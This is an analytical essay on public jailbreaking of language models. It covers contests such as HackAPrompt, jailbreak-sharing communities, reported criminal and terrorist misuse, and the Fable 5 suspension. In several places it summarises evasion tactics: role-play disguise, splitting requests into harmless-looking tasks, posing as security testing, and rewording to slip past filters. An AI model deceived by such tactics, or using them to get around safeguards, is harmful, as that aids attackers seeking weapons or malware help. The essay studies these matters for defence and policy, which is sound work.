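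In Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0* (2024), Schulhoff recalls that a rival team noticed the jump on the leaderboard, looked at the scores for each level and began to suspect that the answer was a long prompt. Several teams eventually worked out the technique. More than one team also came up with the same very short attack on another challenge.

This has some bearing on whether attackers would find jailbreaks anyway. People competing for the same prize on the same target seem to rediscover each other's techniques, and a hint that a technique exists can be enough for them to find it. But contestants could learn from a public leaderboard, while a criminal usually can't see how well a researcher is doing.

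The organisers had followed what they considered best practice and believed their challenges were robust. Contestants solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution. On the practice page, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded, with little difference between the three models. Of the 41,596 prompts that contestants formally submitted, 83.2% succeeded, presumably because most people tested their prompts first.

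### Twenty-nine techniques

Schulhoff and colleagues compiled a taxonomy of 29 techniques by listing those other researchers had named, merging duplicates and adding new ones from the contest. The taxonomy shows when one technique is a type of another, as misspelling is a type of obfuscation, and when one is a component of another. This suits combined attacks better than the MLCommons rule of filing each attack under a single dominant mechanism. Nearly all the attacks in the contest, successful or not, combined two or more instructions.

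The taxonomy was also supposed to show defenders where to focus. The researchers had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the prompts, and its labels matched theirs about 75% of the time. Simple and compound instructions appeared in almost every prompt. The paper gives one technique as the most common after those in its text, but a different one in a chart caption. Defenders would want a more reliable count before deciding what to work on.

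### Publishing the prompts

The organisers told entrants on the contest's official page, AIcrowd's *HackAPrompt 2023* (2023), that they planned to publish every prompt. Schulhoff and colleagues also told the sponsors of this plan in advance. They gave AI companies no early access, so this was full disclosure rather than coordinated disclosure.

Schulhoff and colleagues defended the decision mainly by saying that plenty of jailbreaks were already online and that the dataset contained nothing harmful. The lack of harmful content is a good reason, since the prompts mostly produce a silly phrase. The availability of other jailbreaks is a weaker one. If the dataset added no significant new weaknesses, then apart from its size, it also gave defenders little they couldn't have found elsewhere. The researchers also say the contest turned up new techniques, including the one that needed very long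 prompts.

They also saw that the data could help both defenders and attackers. Certain words are more common in attacks, so a simple program that counts words might detect an attack, but an attacker who knows those words can avoid them.

HackAPrompt now offers two datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. The one from 2023 has about 602,000 rows. The other has about 16,900 and comes from a track named after Pliny the Liberator in the 2025 contest.

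### The 2025 contest

HackAPrompt 2.0 came closer to real jailbreaking. Learn Prompting announced five tracks, whose targets included chatbots, AI agents and robots. In June 2025 it was running one of these tracks with OpenAI, on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It soon added four harder challenges to this track, extended the deadline and raised the prize pool to $65,000. The contest's other sponsors included the security companies Cato Networks and Pangea.

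The organisers promised $100,000 in prizes for the whole contest in some announcements and up to $500,000 in others. HackAPrompt has given away over $100,000, according to an unofficial copy of its website.

Neither of the two public datasets comes from the weapons track. It would be much harder to argue that prompts from that track contain nothing harmful, since a successful entry might include real information about a weapon. In practice, Learn Prompting evidently treats some kinds of jailbreak data differently from others.

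### What reached the developers

OpenAI's support for both contests is the clearest documented link to a developer. OpenAI presumably expected to learn something when it paid for a contest on weapons, but its support doesn't show what it did with the results.

The HackAPrompt paper also has some documented use in teaching. *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) describes a half-day tutorial for AI researchers that includes the paper in its material on attack strategies.

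The organisers claim much more. Learn Prompting's *Win $500K in Prizes in an AI Safety Competition* says that teams at OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Intuit and other companies have used the 2023 dataset to help make their models safer, but it doesn't name the models or say how much safer they became. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have cited the work. A citation shows that a company's researchers knew of the contest, but they may have mentioned it only as background.

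In *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0*, Schulhoff says the contest achieved all its goals, including fostering a joint effort to make AI safer. The results he lists, the dataset and a paper that won a conference prize, are real achievements but don't measure safety.

The HackAPrompt prompts are public, so anyone could measure the effect of training a model on them, as Jiang and colleagues did with WildJailbreak. The effect might be small for current models. Schulhoff and colleagues warned in 2023 that prompts stop working as companies update their models, and at least 6,000 of the HackAPrompt prompts already worked only some of the time. A model trained on them would also mostly learn to ignore attempts to make it print one phrase, unless that training carried over to other requests.

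### What participants learned

To find out whether a contest teaches people to defend models, researchers would have to test the participants before and after it, preferably on a defensive task such as spotting attacks or designing a safer application. A comparison group would also help, as it would have for the virus-writing course at Calgary. Published accounts of contests and classes mostly report how many people took part and how often their attacks worked.

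*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) gives the most detail. It analyses a ten-day capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into practice systems and collect a hidden string from each. The security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran the contest in September 2025, with 11 challenges. About 98% of active players solved the introductory challenge and 34% solved the last, which needed several steps.

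The 98% overstates how many people can learn the basics, because Bozdemir and colleagues counted a player as active only after solving at least one challenge, which excludes everyone who tried and failed. Of the 504 people who registered, 42% solved the introductory challenge and 15% solved the last. Those percentages understate how many people can learn, because many who sign up for a contest never start.

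Half of the active players solved their first challenge within about 20 minutes of opening one, which suggests that many already knew what to do or that the first challenges needed little skill. Of the 124 teams that solved ten or more challenges, 73 solved the last one, compared with only one of the 93 other active teams. Practice on the earlier challenges may have prepared people for the last, or the stronger players may have done better throughout. We can't tell which, because players weren't tested at the start.

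Bozdemir and colleagues also conclude that tricking a model into a wrong judgement is easier than extracting secrets from it, because players solved 82.5% of the wrong-judgement challenges and 74.6% of the secret-extraction challenges. But there were only two wrong-judgement challenges, and the nine about secrets included the very hard last one. Without it, the average for secrets rises to about 80%, and most of the difference disappears. The paper recommends more training in multi-step attacks but doesn't test any.

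Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) reports 621 participants and 370,724 submissions in another contest. Participants got a lot of practice, but these numbers don't measure what they gained from it.

Classes have produced similar evidence. Giarrusso and colleagues used their students' attacks to test GPT-5 rather than to assess the students. Nagireddy and colleagues had run their tutorial twice before, once for 30 to 40 people, and report that "crowd engagement was the highlight of both events". Sensibly, their tutorial also includes half an hour on what red-teaming cannot fix, a topic with no obvious place in a contest.

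*Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop for people who work on online safety, including regulators and academics. The organisers taught participants some techniques, gave them example prompts and had them question chatbots posing as a therapist and a history tutor. One model kept to appropriate boundaries in English, but in Spanish it gave unsolicited advice on infidelity. When a participant playing a depressed person asked for the tallest buildings in New York, a chatbot listed them. People new to red teaming who have relevant experience can evidently find problems that a list of famous jailbreaks would miss. Weedon and colleagues say the workshop also covered how to turn findings into recommendations, but they don't report whether participants improved at this.

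*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes perhaps the most useful design for teaching defence. Teams first built defences to stop a model revealing a secret, then tried to extract the secrets protected by other teams, so each team could see its own defence tested. Adding a second round of defence would show whether attacking had taught the teams anything.

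One HackAPrompt winner, Christopher Carnahan, wrote a blog post about what he gained, *How a $5000 Prompt Injection Contest Helped Me Become a Better Prompt Engineer*, which Schulhoff and colleagues list. Going by the title, he learned to write better prompts. Learn Prompting was founded to teach that useful skill, but writing better prompts isn't the same as protecting a system.

### From contest winner to paid tester

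Valen Tagliabue is the organisers' favourite example of how a contest can benefit a competitor. He was among the 2023 winners and co-authored the HackAPrompt paper. Fady Yanni, Learn Prompting's chief operating officer, wrote in a newsletter that Tagliabue, whose background is in psychology and biology, also won $23,000 in Anthropic's public challenge. According to the unofficial copy of HackAPrompt's website, he now researches red-teaming full time for leading AI companies.

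His career shows that an open contest can find talented people employers might overlook, since a company hiring by qualifications would probably not have looked for a psychologist. He has used his skills for defence, as advocates of teaching jailbreaks hope people will.

It is less clear that the contest taught him those skills. The 2023 challenges rewarded exact control of a model's output, and "please" was noticeably rarer in successful prompts than in unsuccessful ones. The emotional manipulation Tagliabue is known for may owe more to psychology or later practice. He is also one winner among more than 2,800 entrants, so we can't infer from his success what happened to a typical participant.

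Learn Prompting says leading security companies have hired many of its competition winners as red-teamers, but it doesn't give a number. Its announcement refers to the winners of HackAPrompt 2.0, which had not yet taken place, so it presumably means the 2023 winners. Even an exact count of those hired would leave out entrants who later misused what they had learned, and those entrants have good reason not to tell the organisers.

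### DEF CON and the Gray Swan Arena

In August 2023 the hacking convention DEF CON held a public red-teaming exercise backed by the White House. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a winner's account. The writer joined more than 30,000 hackers in Las Vegas, hoping to learn as much as possible about red-teaming AI. Learn Prompting calls HackAPrompt twice as large as the White House event, but doesn't say whether it is comparing people or prompts.

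The Gray Swan Arena is a more permanent community, where about 15,000 people attack AI systems, according to Forbes BiH. One of them, Cameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, started because he enjoyed watching models fail. In nearly a year he attempted more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He says he came to see how much the testing matters as people began using AI for serious crimes. His interest in defence seems to have grown with practice, though he already worked in security. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a focus on AI agents and $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

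There is better evidence that Gray Swan's work reaches developers than that HackAPrompt's data does. Eleven system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's risks and safeguards, mention the company. Gray Swan also uses attacks from the Arena to help train Cygnal, its filter for a model's inputs and outputs. None of this required publishing the attacks, but without a public dataset, outsiders can't study them or check how well Cygnal works.

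### Whether unlimited attacks make teaching pointless

By December 2025 Schulhoff had become a harsh critic of companies that sell guardrails, meaning filters and similar checks around a model. "Guardrails do not work," he says in Lenny's Podcast's *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, an unofficial transcript of an interview. He argues that someone determined enough to trick GPT-5 will also have no trouble getting past the guardrail, and he calls vendors' claims to catch everything a lie. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, he believes we have avoided serious harm so far only because AI agents can't yet do much damage.

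*Sander Schulhoff on AI Security and Guardrails*, an unofficial summary of the interview, lists his main reasons. One is that the number of possible attacks is practically infinite, so a vendor can test only a tiny fraction of them. Another is an "intelligence gap", presumably because a filter is usually a smaller model than the one it protects. Wei and colleagues had a similar worry.

In the interview he makes this claim more strongly than in 2023, dropping the "perhaps" from the HackAPrompt paper's statement that "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain". The paper also concluded that prompt-based defences do not work and that having one model check another isn't foolproof.

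A filter that looks for forbidden content doesn't have to recognize every attack, even though the possible attacks may be unlimited. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's or OpenAI's model in its tests. In the capture-the-flag contest, 96 of the 170 teams that opened the last challenge failed to get past its layered defences. Experts have broken even the best guardrails, so Schulhoff is right if a guardrail has to stop every determined expert. But some guardrails clearly do work if they only have to make an attack take a lot of time and effort.

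His standard makes more sense for an agent that can send money or delete files, where a single successful attack may be enough. It also makes sense as a reply to a vendor who promises to catch every attack. He runs a testing platform and offers a red-teaming course, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but so do the vendors he criticises.

His view conflicts with one reason for teaching jailbreaks. If attacks are unlimited and filters can't keep up, there is little point in learning 29 techniques in order to block each one. His view is also hard to reconcile with Learn Prompting's description of the 2023 dataset as a "treasure trove" for building stronger defences.

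It doesn't conflict with teaching people how easily models fail. An engineer who has fooled a chatbot in 20 minutes may be less willing to give one access to customers' records, and more likely to design a system in which a fooled model can't do much harm. Schulhoff similarly calls for combining traditional computer security with knowledge of AI. But a few demonstrations might teach that lesson just as well as a contest with hundreds of thousands of prompts, and they would give potential attackers much less practice.

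## Open jailbreak communities compared with formal red-teaming

Contests like HackAPrompt have rules, judges and an end date, but much jailbreaking happens without them, in forums and chat groups where people swap jailbreaks. One such group is BASI, a Discord chat server that Pliny the Liberator runs. The Guardian's April 2026 article on Tagliabue also covered David McCarthy's group of nearly 9,000 people. These groups already practise the open sharing that advocates want more of, so their record should provide some evidence of whom such sharing helps.

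### Who posts and who reads

The most thorough count is in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which covers 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. That seems likely, although one person may use several accounts, and someone who posts once may have been practising for months. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The busiest shared 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

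Far more people read jailbreaks than post them. The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but the researchers found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there, or 1.4%. They looked for prompts in a standard format, so the true share may be somewhat higher. If McCarthy's group followed the same pattern, little more than a hundred of its members would have contributed a jailbreak. Open sharing therefore mostly teaches people who don't post, and researchers know very little about them.

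Researchers know more about jailbreakers who are willing to talk. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with dozens of people from many backgrounds who try to make language models fail. It defines the activity as manual, "limit-seeking" and "non-malicious", and describes it as heavily dependent on teamwork and an "alchemist mindset", which presumably means experimenting without a settled theory. This fits what Pliny and Tagliabue say about themselves. But fraudsters have little reason to agree to an interview, and because the definition excludes malice, the study can't show how common malice is.

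The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) describes a more mixed group. Some jailbreakers said they wanted to understand AI's limitations and improve safety, while others wanted content that the platforms forbid. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks resembled ordinary prompts for games and stories. Some people who wrote these jailbreaks may have wanted only fiction without refusals, though role-play is also a common way to disguise other requests.

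### How jailbreaks spread, and when they don't

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared prompts from each of these small groups, which lasted 42 days. For the 11 larger groups, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days, probably because people copy what works.

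The oldest large family of jailbreak prompts, a simple form of role-play, appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Prompt-sharing websites were usually last, 23 days behind on average, but from September 2023 they supplied over three quarters of the jailbreaks.

One family took much longer, 142 days, to spread from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which people explicitly asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* likewise reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so that AI companies won't close the loophole. A community can thus be open to newcomers and still keep its best work from the developers who could fix the flaw. This is bad for defence, since many potential attackers see a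 jailbreak that the developers may not.

The ecosystem has since become more specialised, according to Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks online threats. In IT Brew's summary of his 2026 study, people discover jailbreaking on 4chan, develop techniques together on Discord and sell their products on Telegram. They also advertise on X, often with links to Discord servers, though Aliapoulios called this last observation "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

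Some platforms have tried to stop users from sharing jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb reports that by December 2025, Reddit had banned its ChatGPT jailbreaking forum, X had prohibited jailbreaking in its terms, and GitHub was removing jailbreak collections. Displaced users were moving to Discord. Such bans probably keep jailbreaks from some casual readers, but they also move committed users to places that developers and researchers find harder to monitor. Evidence from 2023 suggests that material on Discord can stay there for months.

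### What counts as red-teaming

Many people in these groups call what they do red-teaming, and Inie and colleagues use the word the same way. But if red-teaming requires the defender's consent, a hobbyist who attacks ChatGPT for fun and posts the result isn't red-teaming.

Professionals don't agree on what "red-teaming" means. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent cases in the AI industry and the research literature, and found significant questions about what the term covers, what part red-teaming can play in regulation and how it relates to the older practice in computer security. They think that red-teaming may be useful as a "big-tent idea", but that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

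*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming to military war games, where a red team examines whether a whole plan makes sense. The paper criticizes AI red-teaming for narrowing to a search for technical flaws in models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a broader practice at Microsoft, where a team imitates real attacks on complete products, guided by an explicit scheme of who might attack and how.

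A company can say that its model has been through red-teaming and mean a planned test of the product, while a forum can say that red-teaming makes AI safer and mean a thread of prompts. Evidence that planned tests help doesn't show whether such threads do.

### What formal teams do differently

A formal red-teamer has permission to attack a system. The developer, or someone acting with its agreement, chooses the system and defines success, as Anthropic did in its bounties. A forum member normally has no such agreement and may be breaking the developer's terms of use. IT Brew notes that breaking a model's usage policy can be safe and legal, even though it makes other misbehaviour possible, and that the small difference between legal and criminal activity is one reason real criminals are hard to track.

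Developers usually design a formal exercise around the harm that worries them. People in open groups attack whatever interests them. This is sometimes a strength, because they may try things no test plan includes. But they also spend a lot of effort getting models to swear or write erotica, and a developer learns little from that about whether a model would help with weapons. On the website where users had to name their target, nine in ten jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, so some models got very little attention.

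Formal teams also keep better records. Davies, for example, reports that a jailbreak took his team about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Forum posters rarely report how many attempts failed or whether anyone checked the answer. Shen and colleagues found that comments under posts often focused on whether the jailbreak worked at all. Votes and comments provide crude peer review, but people who vote for a prompt may never return to report that it has stopped working.

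The formal side looks weaker at handling reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak. Where a channel exists, it usually requires an overly broad non-disclosure agreement, and the developer grades the report by criteria outsiders can't see. They want developers to open public channels and publish their criteria, and later want an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks much of what CERT/CC does for software flaws.

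Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, to three other organisations whose models they had tested and to one of the prompt-sharing websites. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report. If a university team gets so little response, a hobbyist with no institution behind them can hardly expect more. Posting a jailbreak publicly takes minutes and brings immediate recognition, so poor reporting channels probably lead some people to publish findings they would have been willing to report privately.

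Incentives can distort formal work too. A paid tester depends on the company for the next contract and may have promised not to criticise how it responds to the findings. Forum members are free to embarrass a developer publicly, as Hobbs embarrassed English lockmakers. A developer who ignored a private report may react to a public one.

### Whether posting leads to repairs

Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks that people had posted online, chosen from the 11 largest families. They tried them on 390 questions that OpenAI's policies forbade, from requests for malware to requests for legal advice. A March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and an average of 68.5% with one. Five of the jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for over 240 days.

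Separate filters did little to stop jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation filter reduced the success rate by nine percentage points, and the two other filters in the study reduced it by three points or less.

Against the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, however, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks had success rates below 10%. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. So developers do sometimes repair jailbreaks that circulate in public. But when the researchers altered 5% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 48% to 78%, and with 10% altered it reached 86%. Anyone in a forum could have made changes on that scale. OpenAI seems to have taught its system to recognise particular texts.

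The repair is also weak evidence that public sharing itself helps, because OpenAI may have acted on the posts, the researchers' private report or its own logs. A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every jailbreak people try on it. It therefore learns less from publication than everyone else does, unless people had been using the jailbreak only on a rival's model or the company had not noticed that it worked.

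### People and techniques that cross over

Researchers have learned a lot from these communities. Simple role-play jailbreaks were circulating in January 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. Wei and colleagues later compared their own attacks with popular jailbreaks from a sharing website, and FAR.AI gathered some of its techniques from forums and chat servers.

Some people also move from open jailbreak communities into professional red-teaming. Tagliabue is the best-known example, and bounties and standing contests such as the Gray Swan Arena give others a paid way to do the same. Non-specialists also attempt jailbreaks, and *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) observed 92 people with varied expertise writing them.

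This traffic shows that communities produce things defenders can use, but not that those things had to be public. WildTeaming took its tactics from chat logs, not from a forum, and Gray Swan collects attacks without publishing most of them. Academic researchers are the main exception. They have no access to developers' logs, so most studies of older jailbreaks would have been much harder without public collections.

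### Evidence of malicious use

In January 2025, Google's threat-intelligence group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* a handful of cases in which people copied publicly available jailbreaks, added a request such as one for malware, and tried them on Gemini, which refused. More often, attackers just rephrased a request or sent it again.

More successful attackers may not need a forum's help. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. They had jailbroken the model by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and presenting it as legitimate security testing. They seem to have designed the jailbreak for their own operation instead of copying a well-known prompt.

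A lot of misuse may require no jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network linked to Russia that used ChatGPT to translate and write social media posts, and a scam in which accounts posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. There is little reason for a model to refuse to translate a post or write a friendly message. The harm comes from how someone uses the text, and a developer is more likely to discover that use by investigating accounts than by studying jailbreaks.

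In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Emma Stevens, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, says that early jailbreaks were mostly unverified and often failed. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Bitsight found people on forums, Telegram and other places where criminals talk moving beyond fixed prompts to more elaborate methods. Bitsight sells threat intelligence, so it may benefit from reporting a growing threat, and discussion of jailbreaks doesn't prove that any crimes succeeded. The finding still suggests that criminals are learning from failure much as hobbyists do.

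Threat reports are also biased toward failed jailbreaks, because a failure tends to leave a refusal or a filter alert, while a success may look like an ordinary conversation. Suppose 100 criminals try public jailbreaks and 10 succeed. If the developer notices half of the failures but only one of the successes, it will count 45 failures and one success, and estimate a success rate of about 2% instead of 10%. Google's report is therefore good evidence that some criminals copy public jailbreaks, but it isn't a reliable guide to how often this works.

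### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

The most serious account of jailbreak training comes from former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria. A study published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 of them. News organisations in several countries covered the study, but their stories about jailbreak training in the group all rely on these interviews, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

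HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports accounts from former members of two rival jihadist factions. Those from Islamic State West Africa Province said that foreign operatives repeatedly visited their camps between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and teaching selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Former members of the other faction described similar training from other jihadist contacts.

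Both factions then set up AI units, which managed accounts on several platforms and answered questions from fighters. When a chatbot refused, the units could ask the outside trainers for help or switch to another account. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander said. They named chatbots from all the leading American companies and China's DeepSeek.

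If these accounts are accurate, teaching jailbreaks can help attackers. A few trained people could serve a whole organisation, and ongoing support mattered as well as the initial lesson. Such a group poses a different threat from a lone user who pastes in an old prompt. Juelich wants developers to test safeguards against trained groups that share methods, change accounts and "keep coming back". Few of the benchmarks described earlier do this.

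The interviews are much less clear about what the jailbreaks achieved. In the best-known story, reported in The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*, fighters told a chatbot what motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and used its advice to cross a trench around a military base. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A chatbot might well answer that question without a jailbreak. Other former members described help with explosives and attack planning, which safeguards should have blocked, and one said this help had made the group's bombs more powerful.

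Nobody outside the group can easily check these memories against the conversations. HSToday reports that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks, or assess whether the same methods work on the latest safeguards. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo says that the study documents uses of AI only from 2023 and 2024. Most of the defences that did well in later tests came after that.

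Prothom Alo also reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of technology, infiltrated a forum where Islamic State supporters taught each other to get round safeguards. The German broadcaster DW cites Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, a group that fights online threats (unrelated to the Chinese AI company). They found extremists on Telegram sharing prompts, working out together how to get the answers they wanted and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. In 2024 ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, had already warned that ill-intentioned users were jailbreaking models to get material for radicalising and recruiting people.

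Analysts disagree about how much this changes terrorism. Juelich, in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), argues that Boko Haram is only the start. CSIS, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and cautions that many claims rest on imagined worst cases. Both could be right, since gradual improvements in bombs and tactics can still kill many people.

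### Whether public sharing caused any of this

HSToday's summary of the study doesn't mention the public jailbreak communities. The trainers may have taken their methods from Reddit, worked them out themselves or learned them from other jihadists. In 2023 they wouldn't have needed to invent any, because jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4 more than 95% of the time were online for anyone to copy, though that doesn't prove the trainers copied them.

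The case therefore supports the premise that determined attackers will get hold of jailbreaks, and shows that they will teach each other in private regardless of what researchers publish. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that they would have managed equally well if nobody had published anything.

Developers have the records to check how often serious misuse involves jailbreaks that were already public. They could compare the prompts from accounts they banned for such misuse with dated public collections, and count how many match a jailbreak published earlier. The count would miss misuse that developers never noticed and misuse of downloaded models.

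Attackers can also turn to models with published weights, which Davies reports are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the CSIS report, told the New York Times that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point put questions about terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them with published weights, in one attempt each and without jailbreaks. It treats its results as a lower bound on what an attacker could get. Repeating the test with jailbreaks from public forums would show how much the forums help attackers.

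Whether publishing jailbreaks makes models safer probably depends on the subject. If an expert can break a model's safeguards in ten minutes, a published jailbreak saves a skilled attacker very little time, though it may help a beginner. It saves much more when the same expert needs five hours, as Davies found for biological misuse. The number of posts in a forum doesn't measure that risk, because a single working jailbreak for biological weapons could do more harm than a thousand that make a chatbot swear.

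## Claude Fable 5: one reported jailbreak and the rules for sharing such reports

In June 2026 the US government acted on a report of a single jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew its newest public model three days after releasing it. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could also get from other models. The government and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. AI companies have since drafted two such measures, but outsiders who find a jailbreak still have few places to report it.

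### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic says this model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was open to the public and had filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

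Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the company expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

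On 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, although the directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

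On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. By then, defenders had spent two weeks without a tool meant for them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when it made its first statement. Anthropic later said the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

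Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. It said the flaws were minor and already known. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

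These results are strong evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing special. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, doesn't describe how, and had a product to restore. The tests also cover only what was in the report. A technique that gets such a capable model to look for simple flaws might also get it to look for hard ones that no weaker model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but doesn't describe any attempt to use it to find harder flaws.

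The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the list of flaws. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. It classes finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk, and says it blocks models from generating exploits automatically. By these categories, the safeguards let through something they were meant to stop, even if the code was trivial. Anthropic didn't mention exploit code in its statement of 12 June, and later called the behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description is reasonable in one sense, because defenders often write such code to confirm that a flaw is real.

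The dispute is about whether the safeguards failed and whether the failure helped attackers. Anthropic's evidence mostly concerns the second question. The government could have accepted all of Anthropic's test results and still been alarmed that the safeguards of an unusually capable model had failed at all. We can't tell whether that was its view, because the public knows its reasoning mainly through Anthropic.

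Anthropic explains the failure with what it calls a safety margin. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak can get past some of the blocking without reaching anything dangerous. It calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets into this margin, narrow if it obtains one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

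Anthropic also argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, they would essentially halt all new releases. The record supports this, since Davies's team has broken the safeguards of every frontier model it has tested. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic responded quickly to the report, working with the government to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That rate may not hold for variants of the technique. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, even though Anthropic itself considered the reported behaviour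 routine.

### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to compare the severity of flaws. Jailbreak researchers had tried to build an equivalent before the Fable 5 dispute. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, for example, describes a system that scores jailbreak methods on severity, flexibility and real-world impact. But developers and governments had not agreed on one.

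In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

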